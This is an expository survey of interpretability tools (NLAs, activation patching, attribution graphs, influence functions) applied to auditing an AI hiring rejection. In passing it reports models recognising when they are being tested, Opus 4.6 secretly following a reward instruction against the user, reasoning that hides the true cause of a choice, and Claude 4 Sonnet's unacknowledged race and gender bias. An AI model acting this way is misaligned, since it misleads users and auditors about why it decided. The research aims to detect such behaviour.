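NLA descriptions often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and one description of the resulting activation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that was not in the text. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training.

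When the researchers compared the descriptions with the original texts, general themes were right more often than details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. They therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to repeated claims, and check factual statements against the text. Before relying on a finding, they try to confirm it with another method.

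These rules work better for claims about the text than for claims about what the model inferred from it. Suppose a description of Karim's application mentions maternity leave, but the application doesn't. An auditor who checked the claim against the text would discard it as an invention. But the model may have inferred maternity leave from the gap. If so, the claim would be the most important evidence in the case. Similarly, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers later found evidence that they were right to take these references seriously.

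Šekrst and Geld object to the way NLAs are scored. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If the second part said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording shifted the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up but doesn't know what he did.

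In Karim's case, mentioning an employment gap and a foreign degree might be enough to identify the activation. But the auditor needs to know what the model inferred from the gap, which the reconstruction score may not measure.

Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness in human introspection. In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers could expose false reasons only because they had a separate record of the original choice. Psychologists learned to distinguish a report of what someone was attending to, which can be reliable, from an explanation of why they made a decision, which requires inference. Likewise, an NLA's account of what the model was reading is more believable than its account of why the model acted. The verbaliser is also further from the process it describes than a person is, because it interprets a single stored activation after the event.

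Two experiments on NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B support the objection. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, although the test probably missed some that mattered. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between two descriptions of an activation. It ranked the right description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong description differed only by one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it ranked the right one higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 conversations. Both experiments tested claims about the text, which anyone can check, rather than claims about the model's reasons.

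The original paper contains better evidence than the score. The first line of the couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA description at the end of it indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description so that it was about a mouse and cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations, and added it to the model's own activation:

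h_new = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

In another experiment, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is more impressive than the rhyme because the edit didn't name the desired output. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

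Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits show that the activation affects the model's choice. They think the activation could contain a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs, since the same edit could work in each case. They also note that the causal evidence came from intervening in the model, not from the reconstruction score. They propose that NLA users separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about its purpose, and treat the part about purpose as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

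An auditor could follow this advice by changing "maternity leave" to "retraining course" in a description of Karim's application, applying the difference and checking whether a rejection became less likely. If it did, that would be some evidence that the model's interpretation of the gap mattered, but a null result would prove little, because the rabbit edit often failed.

Identifying a state is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model has recognised a test. Anthropic found NLA signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld argue that these signs might track test-like formatting instead of a belief about being tested. The distinction would hardly matter to an auditor who only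 wanted to know whether a thousand copies of Karim's application looked like ordinary work to the model.

Bazzani and Mossing have since made NLAs more accurate (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Working with Qwen3-8B, they gave the verbaliser access to activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a condensed version of the activations at earlier tokens. In a short final training phase, a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the improved NLA did better on most of their tests. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had worked less well, because the descriptions became vague and hedged.

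In one of their tests, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, using 32 wordings of the question. For most wordings, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The activations apparently contained information about the writers that the model could not report when asked. A hiring model's activations might similarly contain information about where Karim grew up, even if the model answered that it could not tell.

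Neither the new methods nor longer training improved results on the test closest to Karim's question. Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 cases in which a misleading hint had changed Qwen's answer and 438 in which Qwen would have given the same wrong answer without the hint. They then tested whether a judge model could use the NLA descriptions to tell the two groups apart. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Some of their other scores fell as training continued even though reconstruction was still improving, as one would expect if better reconstruction does not necessarily make the descriptions more useful.

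### Can the tools predict the effect of an edit?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs on ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted in a model. Three of its four authors had also worked on the original NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

The researchers needed many examples of behaviour with known causes, so they built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs each version 30 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge model assesses whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each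 investigation costs one or two dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57 per cent. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did helped little, and Gemma still got the range wrong 73 per cent of the time. The agent identified the names as the cause without examining any activations.

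CHIVE also found reasons that were untrue. Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30 runs. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left position out of their reasons.

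The researchers then turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript of a conversation and a description of an edit, such as renaming the inputs of randomNum. It estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. In some conditions, the predictor could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

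There were 1,294 such claims for Gemma. The table gives the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
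| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, and more tool calls made no difference. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools, but it found none.

The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour and found an explicit causal statement in the NLA outputs for three (0.6 per cent). They found vaguer clues for 47 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour, but also for 30 per cent of those that didn't, and these clues gave the predictor almost no information that wasn't already in the transcript.

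Some NLA descriptions were misleading. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases the descriptions corrected a mistaken prediction, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

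Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not alter them or edit the prompt. The predictor had to predict the effect of editing the prompt, so making the edit would have given it the answer, and altering activations would have come close. The restriction excludes activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with that from another, so the study doesn't show whether such methods would help. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

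Karim's auditor is under no such restriction and can edit her application. The tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can answer cleanly, such as what the model took her gap to mean. CHIVE did not test such questions, but Karvonen and colleagues still treat the result as a warning about them, because researchers have little reason to trust a tool on answers they can't check if it adds nothing on those they can.

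NLAs might be defended as a way to suggest explanations that other methods can then test. To examine this defence, Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzles from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, trained before that paper appeared, and asked for likely causes. Both models named the right cause of the calculator puzzle as their first guess in all ten attempts. For the other puzzles, the right cause was among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Activation tools have done better at exposing behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Such training often leaves content in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt.

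An auditor doesn't need an NLA to suspect that a model treats a woman's employment gap as maternity leave, or to test that suspicion. The auditor could add a sentence to Karim's application that explains the gap, for example by a birth, an illness or a full-time course. If mentioning a birth left her chances unchanged and the other explanations improved them, it would look as though the model had been assuming a birth. This would still be an inference from behaviour, but it would be better founded than a sentence from a verbaliser.

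### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. After about 37,000 examples, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B also matched Opus 4.8 approximately, after training on investigations it had run on itself.

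Some of this ability carried over to hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users described a personal dispute, gave their own opinion of who was at fault and asked for the model's. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. After training, it correctly reported the opinion's influence in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly reported an influence in 9 per cent of the others. The larger model reported the influence in only 11 per cent of the cases where its verdict had changed.

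This does not mean the models were looking inward. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An earlier study of the same two models, which used only hints, found that each had an advantage in predicting itself, so the question is still unsettled for models, as it is for people.

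The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what Karim would want. They tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have changed the outcome were wrong.

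## Tracing and altering the computation behind one output

A description of an activation is only a hypothesis about what a model was doing. To find out whether the activation affected the verdict on Nadia Karim, an auditor has to change it, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the verdict changes. This requires access to the model's weights, and nobody can do it to a human recruiter.

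### Swapping activations between runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) divides activation patching into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes an ordinary input and the software stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered input that leads to a different output. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the software inserts one of the stored activations.

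For Karim's case, the clean input could be her application with a local degree, and the corrupted input the application as she sent it. The auditor takes an assessment the model wrote in one of the new runs, puts the same text in both versions, and looks only at the last word. The usual measure is the margin, which here is the model's score for "advance" minus its score for "reject". Suppose the margin is 2.0 with the local degree and −1.0 with the foreign one. The auditor then inserts the activation from the clean run at the name of the university, halfway up the layers, and the margin rises to 0.5. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the standard formula for the share of the difference that a patch restores:

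recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5

On this measure, half of the degree's effect on the verdict passed through that activation. The auditor can repeat the patch at other layers and tokens to trace how the effect passed through the model.

The answer depends on the measure. If "advance" and "reject" are the only likely words and the temperature is 1, the same three runs give these results:

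| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Probability of "advance" | 88% | 27% | 62% | 58% |
| Verdict at a temperature of zero | Advance | Reject | Advance | Complete |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the margin, because most effects add up on that scale, while probabilities exaggerate changes near the point where the output flips. It also warns that the direction of the patch matters, because an activation can be sufficient to restore the output without being necessary for it, or the reverse. Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity.

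Even a large effect may have nothing to do with the applicant. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons (numbers a layer computes on the way to its output) to zero cut the margin between the cities by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect either, because the values hardly varied from one question to the next. The model depended on these neurons, which by the usual standard made them look like part of its knowledge of capitals, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question. An auditor should therefore replace activations from Karim's run with those from other applications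 instead of with zeros.

### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when the auditor already has an idea of where to look. Auditors can get that idea from an attribution graph, the kind of diagram Anthropic's researchers used to check their account of the rigged calculator. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

The researchers first train a substitute for part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, which processes the information at each token. The substitute replaces the second part with features like those of an SAE. They built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Their best substitute for an even smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts.

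Since 50 per cent isn't good enough, they adjust the substitute for each prompt they study. They add error terms that make up the difference between its calculations and the original's, and they copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. With these in place, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

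contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so software keeps only the features and links that most influence the output. At the default setting, this removes about nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. People then read passages in which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group features that seem to have the same function. Finally, they suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This check is essential because the graph describes the substitute model, which might reach the same answer through a different computation.

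In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) start with a simple case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The other went from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

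The interventions supported the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

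This is much better evidence than a readable description of an activation, because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and got it. In Karim's case, an equivalent test would replace the model's representation of a gap spent raising a child with one of a gap spent retraining, and the output would change from "reject" to "advance".

But graphs don't usually work this well. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only a small part of the computation. Some of the missing computation is in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

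The fixed attention patterns are probably a bigger problem for hiring. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options. It answered "B", for 1945. In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature active on the text following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did that through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. A model that must end with "advance" or "reject" likewise has to gather information from all over a long application, and a graph of its last word might show little more than that it was about to reject the applicant.

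Labels can also be wrong. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on examples of text alone. One feature that they had taken to represent sums ending in 5 responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label such as "lacks recent experience" can't be checked this way, because there is no complete set of cases to test it against.

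### Automatic labelling

Outsiders can make these graphs if they have the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making them on popular open-weight models. Until recently, labelling the graphs took the most effort, at one to two hours of a researcher's time each.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely. Other tests suggested that its groups were as easy to recognise from their descriptions as those made by people. On arithmetic, however, its labels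 were too coarse to show how the model being studied added numbers.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by which words in the prompt drive them and which outputs they make more likely. A language model labels each group, and a second model predicts the group's behaviour from the label. On questions about state capitals, the automatic labels predicted what drove the groups about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and they predicted the groups' effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

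Researchers could recognise a good result for state capitals because they already knew how models answer those questions, but nobody has a reference answer for hiring. Labelling that takes little effort would still let an auditor compare graphs for hundreds of versions of Karim's application, which is safer than relying on one. Patel and colleagues tried something similar on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten graphs for human review, and two were interesting.

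### Editing race and gender out of a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks intervened in models screening job applicants. They tested three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The models read real résumés for IT jobs, with names and pronouns changed to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of principles.

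Realistic prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants, but the gaps varied with the model and the wording. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points in the simple test to 11 when the prompt included Meta's name, the job's locations and text from Meta's careers page. With the same material, the three closed models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

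Claude 4 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé listed about twenty years of technical and supervisory work, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model's reasoning described this experience as transferable to a private company, and the model recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, the reasoning expressed doubt that mostly military experience would put him among the best applicants, and the model rejected him.

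Karvonen and Marks then edited the open-weight models' activations. They ran each model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model's activations vary with, for example, apparent race. While the model read a résumé, software moved every activation to a neutral point on that direction:

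h_new = h − (h · u − m) × u

Here h is the original activation, h · u measures how far h lies along the direction u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If that measure averaged 3 for White-sounding names and 1 for Black-sounding names, the software would set it to 2 for every applicant and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The software did this for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

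The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3. In the simple setting, where there was little bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Acceptance rates moved much further in the realistic setting. The smaller Gemma-3's rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent of applicants, while Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias. But raising disfavoured applicants to the level of the others would hardly lift the average by 13.5 points when the gaps were no larger than 12. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was with everyone.

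### What an edit proves about one applicant

The study is good evidence about the models in general. In one test, the résumés gave no names and suggested race only through the applicant's alumni group, from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the same edit removed most of the gap. The directions came from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the colleges must have affected the verdicts at least partly through the model's representation of race. An auditor who only swapped college names could not have ruled out prestige or location as the cause.

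The results are much weaker evidence about an individual decision. If the model rejects an applicant but accepts the same person after the edit, race may have caused the rejection, or the edit may have made the model more lenient. To tell which, an auditor could make edits of the same size along directions unrelated to race and count how often they also reverse the decision. For the 63 résumés that Claude treated differently, the best evidence that race or gender affected an individual decision came from changing the name, which required no access to the model's internals.

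Changing the degree on Karim's application is likewise simpler than editing the model's representation of it, and easier to defend in court. Editing is more useful for testing whether the model treated her gap as time spent with a child, because her application mentions no child. The auditor could take the direction to edit from a probe trained to tell gaps after a birth from gaps after an injury. If neutralising that direction made the model reject her less often, and neutralising unrelated directions did not, the model had probably inferred a child and counted it against her. The direction might also mix parenthood with something close to it, such as being a woman of a certain age, but that probably wouldn't help the company's defence much.

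This experiment resembles the one with the colleges, but nobody has published it for employment gaps. Karvonen and Marks looked for SAE features related to race or gender that influenced the yes-or-no decision. Models with more of these features seemed to show more bias in the later, realistic tests. However, the researchers had only a few models and many ways of doing the analysis, and they drew no firm conclusion.

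### More than one valid explanation

A circuit is a small subset of a model's internal connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a single task can have many circuits. Researchers who look for circuits have often assumed that a task has only one, and a court that asks for the reason behind a decision makes a similar assumption about reasons.

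Their main example is GPT-2, a small early language model, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit produced the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off.

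Each circuit also passed the usual test of completeness. Switching off either one and keeping the rest of the model cut accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. An investigator who had found only one would have had good reason to call it the mechanism. Repeating the search didn't help, because 20 circuits for the task had only 11 connections in common. Three connections on their own were right 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent.

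Chen and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of subsets in a large network, many of which are bound to produce nearly the same result. Each circuit they found does affect the output, so they don't consider circuits meaningless, but they think researchers should stop presenting a circuit as the only mechanism.

Yavuz found the same problem with single questions. Three small models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, which made the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the final one in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the patched neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each do this alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it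 was higher. Yavuz chose that dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds for hiring, close decisions will be the hardest to attribute to one set of components. Karim's was close, since a 62 per cent chance of "reject" corresponds to a margin of about half a point.

Much of this ambiguity would not matter to her. For example, an expert could name either of two groups of neurons if both carry the information that her degree is foreign. But it would matter if one explanation traced the decision to her degree and another traced it to her employment gap.

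That can happen even in a very simple system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input and two internal parts, A and B, that both copy it. The output is on if either part is on. A and B each explain the output perfectly on their own, and the two explanations are equally small, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. An investigator can resolve the tie by also switching off each part separately. The output stays on both times, which shows that either part alone was enough.

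Karim's gap and her degree could work in the same way. The model would still reject her if only the gap were removed or only the degree were changed to a local one, but it would advance her if both were changed. Neither would be "the" reason, since each would be enough for a rejection, and this would be a fact about the decision rather than a fault in the method. A recruiter could also have two sufficient reasons for rejecting her, and would probably mention only the lawful one. Whether a discrimination claim succeeds in such a case depends on the law of causation, which further patching cannot settle.

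An analyst's choices add another kind of ambiguity. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same account of a system under the European Union's AI Act. The act requires developers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale studied GPT-2 on the task with the two names and varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement for the authorities.

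Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common one attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers. When every analyst used the same measure of performance, the disagreement fell only to 59.4 per cent. A separate statement told the person affected which part of the input had mattered. Its simplest form had only two possible values, yet two analysts would still have disagreed 39.5 per cent of the time. That disagreement would matter to Karim, who wants to know which part of her application counted against her rather than which layers were involved.

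One objection is that different circuits may be the same computation described in different ways. Mahale checked this and found that the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The circuits weren't arbitrary, because they yielded more consistent statements than random sets of connections of the same size. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale doesn't claim that the result holds for larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that valid explanations are still not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but companies are likely to use far larger models for screening.

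An expert witness could therefore truthfully tell a court that changing certain activations reversed the verdict on Karim, and that comparable changes elsewhere did not. The claim that these activations were the reason for the verdict would be much harder to defend. The company's lawyers could ask how many analyses the expert had tried, and hire someone to produce an equally accurate circuit with a more innocent label. Mahale proposes that developers file such evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree, with 80 per cent as the loosest standard, but the best result in the study was 73 per cent. An expert who chose the method before seeing any results, and reported how the answer varied with the settings, would be in a stronger position. The simplest protection is to confirm the finding by changing the application itself, because that result doesn't depend on how anyone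 draws a circuit.

### Models built to be interpretable

Some developers try to avoid these problems by training a model to use labelled concepts from the start. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The main network passes its results through a set of these concepts just before the model scores possible next words. Each word's score is then the exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, concepts that training produced without labels, and a remainder. Users can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

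The extra part makes up 4 per cent of the model's weights, and the company calculates that it would make up less than 1 per cent in the largest models. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed roughly constant. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models, although those had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. These are the developer's own measurements on a small model, and they don't show that a model as capable as the best closed ones could work this way.

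If Steerling had screened Karim, an auditor could read off how much a concept such as parenthood had added to the score for "reject", then turn that concept down and run her application again, without training a separate tool or guessing where to look. But the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary neural network computes how active each concept is, so why parenthood became active for an applicant who never mentioned a child would be as hard to trace as in any other model. Some of the influence might also pass through the unlabelled concepts or the remainder, where the auditor would again have to interpret unlabelled numbers.

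The freight company would also have had to choose such a model before screening anyone. If it now trained another model to use labelled concepts, that model would be a different decision maker, and its reasons would not explain why the original model rejected Karim.

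## What the weights leave out: training data, prompts and records

Even a perfect account of the computation that rejected Nadia Karim would not show how the model came to count an employment gap or a foreign degree against people, because that depends on training data that few developers publish. The account would come from the auditor's own run of the model, and the downloaded file can't show whether the freight company used that file with the same instruction on the day it rejected her.

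### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The ideal test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether Karim's chances change. Doing this for billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers approximate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

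Let z be a training example, and let z′ be the word "reject" following Karim's application. The loss L is low when the model gives a text a high probability, and θ stands for the finished weights. The estimated influence of z on z′ is:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how much the loss on z would change if each weight moved slightly. When the gradients of two texts point the same way, adjusting the weights to predict one also helps to predict the other. The Hessian H measures how steeply the average loss on the training data rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse makes a movement count for more in directions where that loss rises less steeply. A positive result means the model would have given "reject" a lower probability if the developer had left z out of the training data.

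Computing the gradient for z requires the text of z, so someone who has only the weights cannot use the formula. The formula also requires heavy approximation, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and either use a crude substitute for the Hessian or omit it.

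*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. The formula assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Retraining the same model with different random choices can change an example's true effect. Removing examples one at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group, which is a serious problem when tracing prejudice. If ten thousand documents portray people with career breaks as unreliable, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although together they might explain the model's prejudice.

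Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training examples behind a model's answers. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to them. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The best figure was 30 per cent for words such as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts.

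Some of the misses were reasonable, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others were less useful. In one test on facts such as the capital of France, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only the city or only the country, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such results could lead to "unwarranted blame".

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further trained a Qwen model on invented facts, so it was certain which documents had taught the model each fact. TRAK, a well-known method for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when only one taught each fact, but found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced its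 success almost to zero.

Part of the trouble was that the evidence sat in a few tokens, while the methods averaged over the whole document. The usual loss made this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

The log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives a token. Once a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the token that states it, so that token contributes almost nothing to the score under the usual loss. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on invented facts, which have a definite token to find, and a vague distrust of people with career breaks probably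 has no such token.

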